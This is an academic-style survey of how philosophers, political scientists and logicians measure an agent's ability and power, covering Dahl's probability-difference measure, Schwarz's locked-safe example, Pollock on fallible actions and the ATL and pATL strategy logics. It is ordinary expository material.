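Costs also affect whether an agent is willing to do something, which Werner covers with a separate notion, "utilitarian intention." An agent with this kind of intention stays committed to a goal only as long as its utility doesn't fall below a certain level. For example, a skipper may be able to cross a reef but refuse to because she could damage her hull.

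### The zero and the unit

As with temperature, we can choose the zero and the unit of a utility scale. If we add the same number to all the skipper's utilities, or multiply them all by the same positive number, every measure will still rank the same route first.

But whether a utility counts as a gain or a loss does depend on where we set the zero. If we subtract 5 from the utility of every outcome, the expected utilities of Safe, Fast and Gamble become −3, −1 and 7. Safe and Fast now count as losses, though the voyages have not changed.

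We therefore need a baseline to call something a benefit. In the example, the baseline was sailing home with the cargo unsold. If someone offers the skipper 5 to hire her ship for the week, she could reasonably use that offer as her baseline instead, and Safe would then leave her 3 worse off. Economists call the 5 an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative she gives up.

People can disagree about the right baseline. Braham discusses a man who hands over his wallet when a robber points a gun at him and demands his money or his life. The man is better off than if the robber had shot him, but worse off than before the robbery. Braham concludes that we must consider where a person's preferences come from before we call that person successful.

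The choice of unit makes it hard to compare agents. If another skipper has the same ship and the same routes but uses numbers ten times as large, her expected ability is 120, even though she isn't ten times as able. One solution is to rescale utilities so that the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. For our skipper these are −50 and 20, so each utility u becomes (u + 50) / 70. Safe then scores about 0.74, Fast 0.77 and Gamble 0.89, and the second skipper gets the same scores. Gamble's score means that it is worth as much to our skipper as a lottery with a 0.89 chance of the best outcome and a 0.11 chance of the worst.

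Rescaling works well for comparing one agent's strategies over a fixed list of outcomes, but the scores depend on that list. If we add a route that could end in a shipwreck worth −500, all three scores rise to between 0.96 and 0.99, even if she would never take that route. Rescaling also treats the best outcome as worth the same to every agent, which may be false.

The pessimistic and optimistic measures depend only on the order of the outcomes. If the damaged hull were worth −100 instead of −50, it would still be the worst outcome, and the best routes under both measures would stay the same. But the expected utility of Fast would fall from 4 to −1, below that of Safe. To use expected utility, we therefore need to know how much better one outcome is than another, which is often hard to find out.

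### When a large prize hides a small chance

Suppose the skipper has a fourth route that reaches port with probability 0.01, and is worth 2,000 if it does and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 20, which is higher than Gamble's, so it becomes the measure of her ability to reach port even though it fails 99% of the time. If she could also sell the cargo to a passing ship for a utility of 30, selling it would count as her best strategy for reaching port, although she would never get there.

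Adding the condition for threshold ability fixes this and makes use of p, which has no effect in Werner's definition. We take the highest expected utility among only the strategies that meet the threshold c. The skipper's expected ability is then 4, from Fast, when c is 0.9, and 12, from Gamble, when c is 0.5. The statement "she can reach port with probability at least 0.9 and an expected utility of 4" is longer than Werner's, but it includes a minimum probability, so a large prize can't make up for a small chance of success.

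### Power as a difference in probabilities

One of Werner's reasons for measuring ability was to study power. Social scientists had already tried to measure power with probabilities and costs. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), starts from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. He measures the amount of power as

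M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B does it if A acts in a certain way, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't.

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 0.01, so M is 0 and Dahl has no power over Jones by this means. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 0.99 and M is 0.98.

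The subtraction removes results that would have happened anyway. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and "commanding" the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, so his best success probability is close to 1, but M is 0. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight.

M can also be negative. If Dahl's son would otherwise stay home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, the father has what Dahl calls negative power. M measures how much A's action changes the chances, and Dahl notes that it doesn't depend on what A intends.

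Another political scientist, James March, had defined an agent's influence as the degree to which it can restrict the range of possible outcomes. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares the two approaches. Read strictly, March's definition has the same weakness as guaranteed ability. The threat to Jones raises the chance that he reads the book from 0.01 to 0.99, but both outcomes are still possible, so the range is unchanged.

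Dahl thinks comparing people's power is harder than defining it. He can get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl believes we cannot say who has more power unless we treat the two cases as comparable, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of action, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. Utility could combine them, but only by using somebody's view of how much an examination matters compared with a parking space.

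M is also difficult to measure in practice. Dahl considers the probability that a bill passes the United States Senate when a senator works for it (p₁), works against it (p₂) or does nothing (p₃). The senator's power in favour of bills is p₁ − p₃, and his power against them is p₃ − p₂. Their sum is p₁ − p₂, which is convenient because it leaves out p₃, and recorded votes don't show when a senator did nothing.

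Dahl and two colleagues used a similar measure to rank 34 senators by their votes from 1946 to 1954. Only three were in the top group for both foreign policy and taxation. But votes don't show who influenced whom. In what Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon, a senator who guesses the result and always votes with the majority would get the highest possible value of p₁ − p₂ without changing anything.

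### The cost of getting one's way

M doesn't include costs. Two professors could each have an M of 0.98 over their students, even if one only has to mention the examination while the other has to spend weeks answering complaints. The economist John Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of Social Power, Opportunity Costs, and the Theory of Two-Person Bargaining Games*, argues that an adequate measure of power must also include the opportunity costs to both sides.

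The costs to A of acquiring or using the power are what Harsanyi calls the costs of A's power. The costs to B of refusing are the strength of A's power over B. If failing the course would cost Jones his scholarship, Dahl has a stronger power over him than over a student who could easily repeat it, even if both would read the book with probability 0.99. The difference would presumably appear if Dahl asked for something more burdensome, such as reading ten books. (Harsanyi develops a different measure of strength for cases where B can also put pressure on A.)

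Harsanyi includes these costs alongside the change in B's behaviour, much as we could list the skipper's success probability and her costs separately. He also counts what Jones stands to lose. Werner's operators use only the utilities of the agent whose ability we are measuring, so they would count Jones's loss only if Dahl cared about it.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, wanted a framework precise enough for questions such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country. He connects power with getting what one wants, and argues that an agent has power over an issue only if it can get its way whichever outcome it wants. A farmer who wants rain and gets it has no power over the weather, since it would have rained even if he had wanted sunshine. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, similarly describes power as the extent to which agents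 can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs.

Goldman's account explains why Braham's slave lacks power. The slave gets what he wants, but he wouldn't if he wanted something his master didn't. The account also avoids the objection about wanting something more, because power depends on what the agent would get if it wanted a particular outcome, however strong its actual desire.

But Goldman also grades power by cost, so an agent has less power the more it has to give up to get its way. This means an agent's actual preferences can again affect how much power it has. For example, two committee members might each be able to win any vote by making a speech, which one would enjoy and the other would dread. If dread counts as a cost, the nervous member has less power, whereas on Braham's definition they have the same power because each can force the outcome. Braham's definition is better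 for describing what the two members are able to bring about, while Goldman's is better for predicting whose views will prevail, since the nervous member will often stay silent.

David Braybrooke criticised Goldman's treatment of both cost and time. In *Power, time, and cost* (1974), Goldman reports the complaint that, on his theory, Richard Nixon already had the power in 1940 to nominate Warren Burger as Chief Justice in 1970. Similarly, a twelve-year-old boy might already have the power to hit the first home run of the 1990 baseball season. Braybrooke thought that Nixon and the boy might have the ability to acquire these powers but didn't have them yet.

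A measure of ability makes the disagreement less stark. In 1940 Nixon was a young lawyer, and even his best strategy gave him only a tiny chance of being president thirty years later with a vacancy to fill. That chance could then rise gradually over his career, and Harsanyi would count the effort of becoming president as a cost of acquiring power. But this calculation already includes becoming president among Nixon's strategies in 1940. The boy's chance of hitting that home run also depends on which strategies we include. It is close to zero if he can use only the skills he has now, and higher if he can practice for years.

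## Which actions are available to the agent?

Nixon's chance in 1940 of one day appointing a Chief Justice depends on which strategies we count as available to him. The same is true of every measure of ability described so far, because each takes the best value over a set of strategies. Adding a strategy to the set can raise that value but never lower it, so being more generous about what an agent could do tends to raise its measured ability.

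### The locked safe

*Ability and possibility* (Schwarz, 2020) discusses Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. She could dial any number on the lock, including the right one, yet most people would say she can't open the safe. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely combinations, from 000 to 999, and she has one try.

Write w for the true combination, p(w) for its probability, which is 0.001, and S(π, w) for the probability that the strategy π opens the safe if the true combination is w. If Maisy's strategy may depend on w, she dials the right number whatever it is. We find the best strategy for each combination and then average the results:

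Σ p(w) × [maximum of S(π, w) over all π] = 1,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 1.

If her strategy may depend only on what she knows, she has to settle on one number for all 1,000 cases. We then average first, and choose the best strategy afterwards:

maximum over all π of [Σ p(w) × S(π, w)] = 0.001.

The average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, since someone who knows w can do at least as well in every case as someone who doesn't. The gap of 0.999 is how much knowing the combination would raise Maisy's probability of success. If the safe holds 500 dollars, the combination is worth 499.50 dollars to her on average. It would be worth less if she had more tries. With 200 tries she could open the safe with probability 0.2 by guessing, and with 1,000 tries she wouldn't need to know the combination.

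She may also learn part of the combination. Knowing the first digit raises her best probability of success from 0.001 to 0.01, the second raises it to 0.1, and the third to 1. The third digit therefore increases her probability of success by a hundred times as much as the first, though each digit rules out nine tenths of the remaining combinations.

The probability of 0.001 describes Maisy's information more than it describes the safe. The manufacturer may have set the combination years ago, and for anyone who knows it, each number opens the safe with probability 0 or 1.

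### Situations the agent can't tell apart

Werner's definition of a strategy already restricts Maisy in this way, because a strategy must prescribe the same choice in situations the agent can't tell apart. Logicians call such a strategy "uniform".

Without the uniformity requirement, a strategy for Maisy could assign any of 1,000 numbers to each of 1,000 situations. That makes 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, one of which always opens the safe. Only 1,000 of them are uniform, meaning that she dials the same number whatever the true combination is.

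Besides requiring a strategy to be uniform, we must judge it across all the situations Maisy can't rule out. If the combination is 448, then "dial 448" is a uniform strategy that opens the safe. If we looked only at her actual situation, we would have to credit her with guaranteed ability, even though "dial 448" fails in 999 of the situations she can't rule out. Werner writes π\*[I] for the set of futures that a strategy π allows, given the agent's information I.

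Schwarz thinks that "Maisy can open the safe" is ambiguous. She can open it "effectively", because something she can do would in fact open it, but not "transparently", which roughly means just by deciding to. Other sentences are more naturally read in the effective sense. When people say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, they don't mean that he can choose to finish in exactly that time.

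The transparent sense matters for blame. Suppose opening the safe would prevent a tragedy. Schwarz argues that Maisy has no obligation to open it and that we wouldn't blame her for leaving it shut, although one of the numbers she could have dialled would have opened it. Her 0.001 probability of success is then more relevant to blame than the probability of 1 she would have if she knew the combination.

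### Information and know-how

Werner claims that information creates abilities. Although learning something reduces the number of possibilities, it increases the number of strategies, because the agent can now respond differently to situations that it couldn't tell apart before. For example, a message that a door is unlocked lets the person who receives it go through without looking for a key.

If Ann plays matching pennies against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, seeing that coin before she chooses raises her best success probability from 0.5 to 1, an increase of 0.5. If the coin instead lands heads 70% of the time, she can already win with probability 0.7 by always playing heads, so seeing it adds only 0.3.

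On this way of calculating, information can't reduce an agent's ability, because the agent can always choose a strategy that doesn't use the information. But people can't always ignore what they know. A golfer may miss a putt because she has learned that it would win the championship.

Maisy lacks information about the world, but an agent can also lack know-how. Werner therefore distinguishes the objective strategies Π, which are logically possible for the agent, from the subjective strategies Δ, which the agent can actually produce with its know-how and limited capacities. In his example, Boris, an average chess player, plays Bobby, a grandmaster. There is a strategy with which Boris would win, and Bobby knows what it is, but Boris can't produce it. The strategy is in Π but not in Δ, so Boris objectively can win but subjectively can't. Werner defines the subjective "can" in the same way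 as the objective one, with Δ in place of Π.

We can't treat Boris's problem like Maisy's, because both chess players see the whole board and the winning strategy is therefore uniform. We also can't average over the different ways the facts might be, because the rules of chess and the position on the board already settle which strategy wins. Schwarz has a simpler case of this kind. Cyril doesn't know the first ten digits of the number π, though he can pronounce every numeral. Those digits couldn't have been different, and standard probability theory gives mathematical truths a probability of 1, so the maximum of the averages for reciting the digits would be 1, as if Cyril knew them. To get a sensible answer, we have to exclude that recitation from his available strategies.

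Suppose the best strategy that Boris can produce himself beats Bobby with probability 0.05. The two cases then come apart as follows.

| Strategies we include | Maisy opens the safe | Boris beats Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| All logically possible ones, with full information | 1 | 1 |
| Those within the agent's skill, with full information | 1 | 0.05 |
| Those within the agent's skill, with the agent's own information | 0.001 | 0.05 |

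A friend could tell Maisy the combination, which would give her information about the world, or show Boris the winning moves, which would add a strategy to Δ that had been only in Π. Werner regards both as ways communication gives agents abilities.

He also admits that Δ does not clearly separate what agents can do from what they realise they can do. Boris may have learned an endgame technique years ago but fail to notice that it applies to the current position. If we include the technique in Δ, his best success probability may be much higher than his actual success rate.

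### Actions that can fail

A list of available strategies may also include actions that an agent can't be sure of performing. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, the philosopher John Pollock (2002) argues that decision theory overlooks this when people apply it to ordinary actions. Its standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value (EV). EV is calculated on the assumption that the agent performs the action, so it ignores the chance that the agent will fail to perform it.

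In Pollock's example, someone is choosing between going to a film and staying at home with a book. The only way to the cinema is by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a strike. Say the film is worth 10, the book 6 and a wasted wait at the bus stop 0. Going to the film has an expected value of 10, so it is the better choice under the rule. But setting out for the film is worth only 5 on average, which is less than the book. The rule makes sense only if the agent can perform the actions infallibly, a hidden assumption that Pollock calls "action omnipotence".

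Restricting the rule to simple actions, such as moving a finger, doesn't solve the problem, because even these can fail. Suppose someone offers you 10 dollars to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes' time or 100 dollars to wiggle your right one, which is currently paralysed. Under the rule, you should choose the right finger, even if the paralysis will probably last.

It seems better to evaluate trying. On that approach, you should choose the right finger only if it has more than a 0.1 chance of moving when you try. Pollock once accepted this answer, but then noticed that people can't always try. If he burns a wooden block in front of you, nothing you do could count as trying to paint it red. Whether you can try depends on what you believe. If he only tricked you into thinking the block had burned, you still couldn't try to paint it, though someone else could. And if it had burned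 without your knowledge, you might try by switching on paint sprayers you thought were pointing at it.

Evaluating decisions instead of actions doesn't work either. Deciding to run for Congress might anger Pollock's wife, while running might not, because by then she might be excited about it. People also decide to go to the shops and never go. Pollock concludes that no action is infallible in the sense he needs, which is that the agent is certain to be able to try it and certain to succeed if they try.

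His own proposal has to allow for both kinds of failure. He starts with the expected value of trying, which includes the effects of failed attempts. For example, someone who can't shift a boulder may still pull a muscle. Multiplying the value of an action by its chance of success would leave out such effects. He then considers the chance that the agent will be able to try.

Suppose you will get 10 dollars whatever you do. Action A would bring you another 10, but you have only a 0.5 chance of being able to try it. Action B would bring you 1 more for certain. (Either action succeeds if you try it.) Multiplying the totals by the chance of being able to try gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for A and 11 for B, which wrongly favours B. We should multiply only the extra money, which gives 5 for A and 1 for B. Pollock therefore defines

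expected utility of A = p(can try A) × [EV(trying A) − EV(doing nothing, given that the agent can try A)].

The last condition deals with cases where an agent can try an action only if something good has already happened. Suppose she has a tiny chance of winning a 20-dollar note in a lottery. She can try to turn that note round in her hand only if she has won it, so she is already 20 dollars richer when she tries. But turning it round is pointless, and the formula correctly gives it a value of 0.

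Pollock proves that ranking actions in this way is the same as ranking policies of the form "try A if you can try A, and otherwise do nothing" by their expected value. These policies are simple strategies, and a richer one could include a fallback. If the filmgoer can find out by phone whether the buses are running, she can go to the film if they are and read if they aren't. This strategy is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, which is more than either of her original options.

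If we count success as 1 and failure as 0, Pollock's formula becomes

p(can try) × [p(success if the agent tries) − p(success if it could try but does nothing)].

This is close to Dahl's measure of power (the difference that acting makes to the probability of a result) multiplied by the chance that the agent will be in a position to act.

Pollock's argument also shows that when we measure ability by success probability, we must not include achieving the goal among the things we assume the agent can do. If we list "hit the target" as one of the archer's strategies, every possible future of that strategy contains a hit, so both the good archer and the bad one have a best success probability of 1. If we instead list "aim at the centre and release when steady", she may still miss, so her probability of hitting can measure how good she is.

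### Trying something else

Philosophers of language have reached a similar view of strategies while studying the word "can". *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) starts from the conditional analysis, on which you can do something if you would do it if you tried. One objection in the paper involves a lift with faulty wiring, where the ground-floor button takes John to the basement and the basement button takes him to the ground floor. If he tried to avoid the ground floor, he would press the basement button and end up on the ground floor, so the analysis implies that he can't avoid it. By the same reasoning, it implies that he can't avoid the basement, even though he can't end up in both places.

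Their "act conditional analysis" separates the goal from what the agent tries. An agent can do something if and only if

there is some practically available action such that, if the agent tried that action, it would do the thing in question.

John can avoid the ground floor, because pressing the ground-floor button would take him to the basement. The analysis also covers things people do only when they aren't trying to. If David tries to breathe normally for five minutes, he will think about his breathing and spoil it, but he will breathe normally if he writes a paper instead. A golfer who misses an easy shot because of a freak gust was still able to make it, provided that aiming to the right of a certain tree would have worked.

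If we replace "would" with a probability and choose the action with the highest probability, we get the best success probability. The agent doesn't have to be trying to reach the goal under that description, as long as it tries something that gives the goal the highest chance.

Which actions count as "practically available" depends on the conversation. As a rough guide, Mandelkern and colleagues include an action if the agent could reasonably settle on it as a way of reaching the goal, or as a way of not reaching it. The agent must know that the action is such a way. We can judge availability by what the agent knows about its situation or by all the relevant facts. They call the first reading subjective and the second objective.

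Their objective reading is stricter than Werner's. Suppose Smith, an expert darts player, and Susie, a small child, don't know that their darts are slightly too heavy. It sounds true that Smith is able to hit the bullseye and just has to allow for the weight. The same sentence doesn't sound true of Susie, who would almost certainly miss even if someone told her about the darts. So the objective reading supplies missing information but not missing skill, as in the middle row of the table above. Werner's objective "can" also supplies the skill, as long as the strategy is logically possible.

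Schwarz doubts that the contrast between the two readings comes from information. If it did, "can" should respond to information that we add with "if", as "ought" does. But "If the combination is 448, Maisy can open the safe" seems to him just as false as the sentence without the "if" clause (his example uses a longer number). The formulas suggest that this is because, when we suppose that the combination is 448, we know which number would work but Maisy learns nothing.

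### A hundred buttons

Which actions we count can also depend on how finely we divide them. Mandelkern's (2024) seminar handout *Ability vs. control* describes Lucie, who faces 100 buttons. Number 77 disarms a bomb and the other 99 detonate it, but she doesn't know which is which. If her available actions are "push 1", "push 2" and so on, then "push 77" would certainly disarm the bomb, so she is able to disarm it. If they are only "disarm the bomb" and "don't disarm the bomb", then trying to disarm it has a 0.01 chance of success, and she is very unlikely to be able to.

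Ordinary speech allows both descriptions, and people can persuade each other to switch between them. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine someone who denies that a player can win a prize hidden behind one of 100 buttons. A friend replies that the player can push any one of the buttons and that one of them is the winning button, so the player can win. The first speaker might reasonably give in, although the player still doesn't know which button to push.

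Intermediate descriptions of the actions produce stranger results. Mandelkern asks for the chance that Jim can find the one button out of ten that turns on a plane's autopilot. If Jim's actions are "press one or two", "press three or four" and so on, one of the five pairs contains the right button, and choosing that pair would succeed half the time. The act conditional analysis then seems to give 0.5. Dividing the buttons into odd and even instead gives 0.2.

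Mandelkern calls this a serious challenge, because people seem to hear only two answers to the question, 0.1 and 1. He tentatively suggests that we divide actions either as finely or as coarsely as possible.

The puzzle affects only one of the two formulas for the safe. Mandelkern's figures are all averages of maxima, calculated by finding the chance of success under the best action for each position of the correct button and then averaging those chances. If we average each action's chance of success first and then choose the best action, the division into groups makes no difference, provided Jim picks at random within a group.

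| Jim's actions | Average of the maxima | Maximum of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Ten single buttons | 1 | 0.1 |
| Five pairs of buttons | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Odd buttons, even buttons | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "Turn on the autopilot" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The figures in between make sense as measures of partial information. If Jim knew which pair contained the right button, his best probability of success would be 0.5. If he knew only that the button's number was odd, it would be 0.2. In a similar case from Mandelkern, Ann may draw one card from either of two full decks, and he calculates a 7/16 chance that at least one of the decks would give her a club. She would succeed that often if she could see which card she would draw from each deck. Since she can't, her chance is 1/4 with either deck. Stating what the agent knows therefore gives the same information as dividing up the actions, and is much less confusing.

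### Where the list of actions comes from

The act conditional analysis assumes that the agent can at least try the actions on the list. Kearl and Wallace object in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality* that this takes for granted part of what a theory of ability should explain. Their objection concerns basic actions, which people perform without having to do anything else first, such as raising an arm or deciding where to have lunch.

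They adapt the case of the man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet. Mari has the same phobia, but her therapist has misled her into believing that she doesn't. Someone offers her a bowl of red sweets. As far as she knows, she can reach out and take one, so on the subjective reading that action is available to her, and the analysis implies that she can take a sweet. Yet she can't even try. The objective reading gives the right answer because it takes all the relevant facts into account, including her phobia. But then the facts that settle which actions are available already include what Mari is able to try, which the analysis doesn't explain.

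Kearl and Wallace make the same objection to David Lewis's late notes on ability, published after his death. Lewis proposed that you are able to do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action, where an obstacle is something that would stop you even if things were slightly different. This again explains complicated abilities in terms of simple actions. Kearl and Wallace accept that a linguist may take some abilities for granted when explaining which "can" sentences are true, but argue that a philosopher who wants to explain what abilities are may not.

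Kearl and Wallace also borrow a point from the philosopher Barbara Vetter, that people exercise some abilities without trying to do anything. A skilled running back in American football may see a gap and run through it before he has tried or decided to. One could answer that he tries without being aware of it, but Kearl and Wallace think trying would then be too easy to attribute to explain anything. The objection has less force against measuring ability by probability of success, since a strategy specifies what an agent does in each situation and need not mention trying. The player's trained reaction to a gap can be part of his strategy.

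The main objection applies to the probabilistic measures because an "available" strategy is one the agent is able to carry out. The formula for the best success probability doesn't specify which strategies those are, so it can't define ability without presupposing it.

The formula can still measure complicated abilities in terms of simpler ones. If we assume that an archer can draw her bow and point it where she likes, we can use the formula to calculate how well she can hit the target, and few people would question that assumption. Mari's result depends entirely on which actions we assume she can take. Her best success probability is close to 1 if "reach out and take a sweet" is on her list of available actions, and 0 if it isn't.

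We could go back a step and list "resolve to take a sweet" instead. If her hand followed her resolution one time in ten, she would score 0.1, which seems a fair description of someone with a severe but not total phobia. But this assumes that she can make the resolution. Pollock's formula contains the same assumption in its term for the probability that the agent "can try". He mentions that his colleague Terry Connolly wondered whether an addicted smoker can really decide to stop smoking, rather than just say so. For such a smoker, even "decide to stop" may not belong on the list.

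## How does ability depend on what other agents do?

An agent can lose an ability even when it gains new actions, because the result also depends on what other agents do. *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an atomic swap, a contract run by software that lets Anna and Brita exchange assets without having to trust each other. Suppose Anna can ensure that the exchange eventually goes through once both have deposited their assets. The programmers then allow either party to reject the swap. Anna now has one more option, but she can no longer ensure the exchange, because Brita may reject it.

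Anna's best probability of success can't fall when she gains a new strategy, but it can fall when Brita gains one, at least if we assume that Brita might use it. So we have to decide what to assume about Brita before we can measure Anna's ability.

### Success against every response

Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL) makes the most cautious assumption. In its models, all the agents choose their actions at the same time, and these choices together determine the next state of the system. A joint strategy gives each member of a group a strategy to follow. If A is a group and γ is a goal, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true if and only if

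there is a joint strategy for A such that γ holds in every possible future of that strategy, whatever the agents outside A do.

The goal can concern the next moment, some later moment or all later moments. For a one-member group, the definition has the same form as Werner's objective "can".

Bulling and Jamroga use a game with two possible results, r and s, to illustrate how an agent's ability depends on what other agents do. Player 1 chooses α or α′, and player 2 chooses β or β′ at the same time.

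| | Player 2 chooses β | Player 2 chooses β′ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses α | r | s |
| Player 1 chooses α′ | s | r |

This game is matching pennies with different labels. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, so neither can enforce r or s alone. Together they can enforce either result, for example by agreeing to play α and β to get r.

Under ATL, player 1's ability would be the same even if player 2 had chosen β′ in every game for years. Bulling and Jamroga object that other agents may be friendly or indifferent, or may not know enough to do the most damage.

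### Success against a predicted opponent

Bulling and Jamroga's own logic, pATL, replaces "whatever the others do" with a prediction of what they will do. It adds three things to ATL:

- **A prediction**, written ω, which gives a probability to each strategy that the other agents might follow.
- **A success measure**, which takes the group's strategy, the prediction, the present state and the goal, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Bulling and Jamroga use the probability that the goal comes true, which they get by adding up the probabilities of all the responses against which the group's strategy succeeds.
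- **An operator**, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with p and ω attached, which is true if and only if the group has a joint strategy whose success measure against ω is at least p.

The pATL operator expresses threshold ability relative to a prediction of how the other agents will act. Broersen's stit logic also assigns probabilities to others' choices, but those probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. In pATL, the prediction is part of the model and could come from statistics or from watching the others play.

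Suppose player 2 chooses β′ with probability 0.7 and β with probability 0.3. Player 1 can then enforce r with probability 0.7 by choosing α′, or s with the same probability by choosing α, although under ATL he has no power over the result. Switching from α to α′ raises the probability of r from 0.3 to 0.7, so player 1's power over r would be 0.4 by Dahl's measure.

If we know nothing about player 2, we could score a strategy by the fraction of her responses against which it succeeds. Each of player 1's actions leads to r against one of her two responses, so each scores 0.5. Bulling and Jamroga point out that this amounts to assuming player 2 picks her response uniformly at random, which they consider too strong an assumption when we know more about her. The score also depends on how we list the responses. If player 2 gets a third action with the same effect as β′, then α′ leads to r against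 two responses out of three and its score rises to 2/3, though nothing that matters to player 1 has changed.

A prediction must also specify whether the other agents choose once or repeatedly. Suppose a visitor calls at a gate every day, and the porter has a 0.2 chance of letting her in on the first day. If he decides once, at the start, her chance of ever getting in is 0.2 however often she calls. If he decides afresh each day, her chance of getting in within ten days is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and it approaches 1 over time. Bulling and Jamroga call the first kind of prediction a mixed strategy and the second a behavioural strategy. In ATL, the visitor can't enforce her entry in either case, because the porter could refuse her every day.

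### When the others adapt

Under a fixed prediction, player 2 keeps choosing β′ seven times in ten whatever player 1 does. But if player 2 wants to prevent r and notices that player 1 always chooses α′, she can switch to β, and his chance of getting r falls from 0.7 to 0.

No fixed action guarantees him r with probability above 0, but he can do better by randomising, which Bulling and Jamroga's acting group isn't allowed to do. Say he chooses α with probability x and α′ with probability 1 − x. He then gets r with probability x if player 2 chooses β, and with probability 1 − x if she chooses β′. The smaller of these probabilities is highest when x = 0.5, so tossing a fair coin guarantees him r with probability 0.5 whatever player 2 does. This holds even if she knows his strategy, as long as she can't see how the coin lands before she chooses.

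| Assumption about player 2 | Player 1's strategy | Probability of r |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses β′ with probability 0.7, whatever he does | Always α′ | 0.7 |
| Both her responses are equally likely | Any | 0.5 |
| She may choose the response that is worst for him | Always α, or always α′ | 0 |
| She may choose the response that is worst for him | Toss a fair coin | 0.5 |

The figure 0.5 appears in the table for two reasons. If player 2 chooses at random, player 1 gets r half the time without doing anything clever. If she adapts, he gets it half the time only because he tosses the coin.

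Randomising doesn't help against a fixed prediction. If he chooses α with probability x, his chance of r is 0.3x + 0.7(1 − x) = 0.7 − 0.4x, which is highest when he never chooses α. But if the prediction holds only with probability q, and otherwise player 2 adapts, then always choosing α′ gives him r with probability 0.7q, while tossing the coin gives him r with probability 0.5. The prediction is therefore worth relying on only if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

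### Knowing what others intend

Werner also defines an ability that depends on knowing what others will do. An agent has "coordinative ability" to achieve a goal if and only if

there is a strategy π in Δ such that the goal holds in every future in π* that is compatible with what the agent knows about the others' strategies.

In his example, Henry loves Sue and knows that she will be at a chess match at ten tomorrow morning, so he can meet her there. Sue dislikes Henry and would stay at home if she knew his plan, but she doesn't know it, so in this sense she can't avoid him.

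In Werner's definition, knowledge about other agents only rules out some of their strategies. A prediction in pATL makes some strategies more likely than others. If Henry knows only that Sue goes to four matches out of five, he lacks the coordinative ability to meet her at a match, because she may not come. In pATL, he could meet her with probability 0.8.

The definition also doesn't require what Henry "knows" to be true. If Sue decided last night to stay at home and Henry hasn't heard, by this definition he still has the coordinative ability to meet her. Werner does say that an agent's information about another's plans is correct when it doesn't rule out the plans the other is really following, but he doesn't include this condition in his definition of the ability. Adding it would fix the problem.

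Even when Henry has correct information, his ability depends on what Sue knows about him, and he loses that ability if a friend warns her. Werner remarks that people and nations work hard to learn what others intend without letting them notice, and he regards such knowledge as a form of power. Predictions in pATL can fail in the same way, since the prediction that fitted Sue no longer does once she is warned.

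### Why a joint strategy is not enough

A group has what Werner calls "cooperative ability" to achieve a goal if each member has a strategy and the goal holds in every future compatible with all these strategies. For example, Joan and Fred arrange to meet at the tournament at noon. Each can be there at noon, so together they can meet. Werner notes that "can" here means only that suitable strategies exist, not that anyone will adopt them, and getting the members to do so may take a lot of effort.

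Suppose the tournament hall has two entrances and Joan and Fred forgot to say which one they meant. Two joint strategies would work, since they could both go to the north entrance or both to the south. They therefore have cooperative ability, and in ATL it is true that they can enforce a meeting. But if each of them picks an entrance at random, they meet with probability 0.5, or 0.2 if there are five entrances.

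Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007), in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, argue that the existence of a working joint plan is not enough to make a team able to reach a goal. There may be several incompatible plans, and the members may have no way to tell which one the others are following. Ghaderi et al. say that many logics of group ability ignore this problem, which is justified only if the members can communicate as much as they need to agree on a plan.

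The alternative works by elimination. Each member starts with all of its strategies and drops one if it believes another succeeds in every case where the first does and in some where it doesn't. It compares them only against the strategies that the other members might still be keeping. The members repeat this until no one can drop any more. The team is jointly able to reach the goal if every combination of the remaining strategies succeeds. Joan and Fred fail this test because neither has a reason to drop either entrance, so in some of the remaining combinations they go to different ones.

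Ghaderi and colleagues test the definition on a family of small games, which we can illustrate with two people raising flags. Pat knows whether a storm is coming. Quinn doesn't, but she knows that Pat knows. Pat raises his flag or leaves it down, and Quinn sees his choice before deciding whether to raise hers. They have not agreed on a code.

| Goal | If a storm is coming | If no storm is coming | Jointly able? |
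|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Only Pat raises a flag | Only Quinn raises a flag | Yes |
| Easier | Quinn leaves hers down | Quinn raises hers | No |
| Easiest | Quinn leaves hers down | Quinn raises hers, or both leave theirs down | Yes |

With the strict goal, Pat has to raise his flag in a storm and leave it down otherwise, so Quinn can do the opposite of what he does. The easier goal doesn't require anything in particular from Pat, so he could raise his flag to signal either a storm or good weather. Either code would work if Quinn knew which one he was using, but she doesn't. With the easiest goal, Pat is certain to succeed in good weather if he leaves his flag down, so he has no reason to raise it. Quinn can work this out and leave hers down whatever he does, which succeeds in both kinds of weather.

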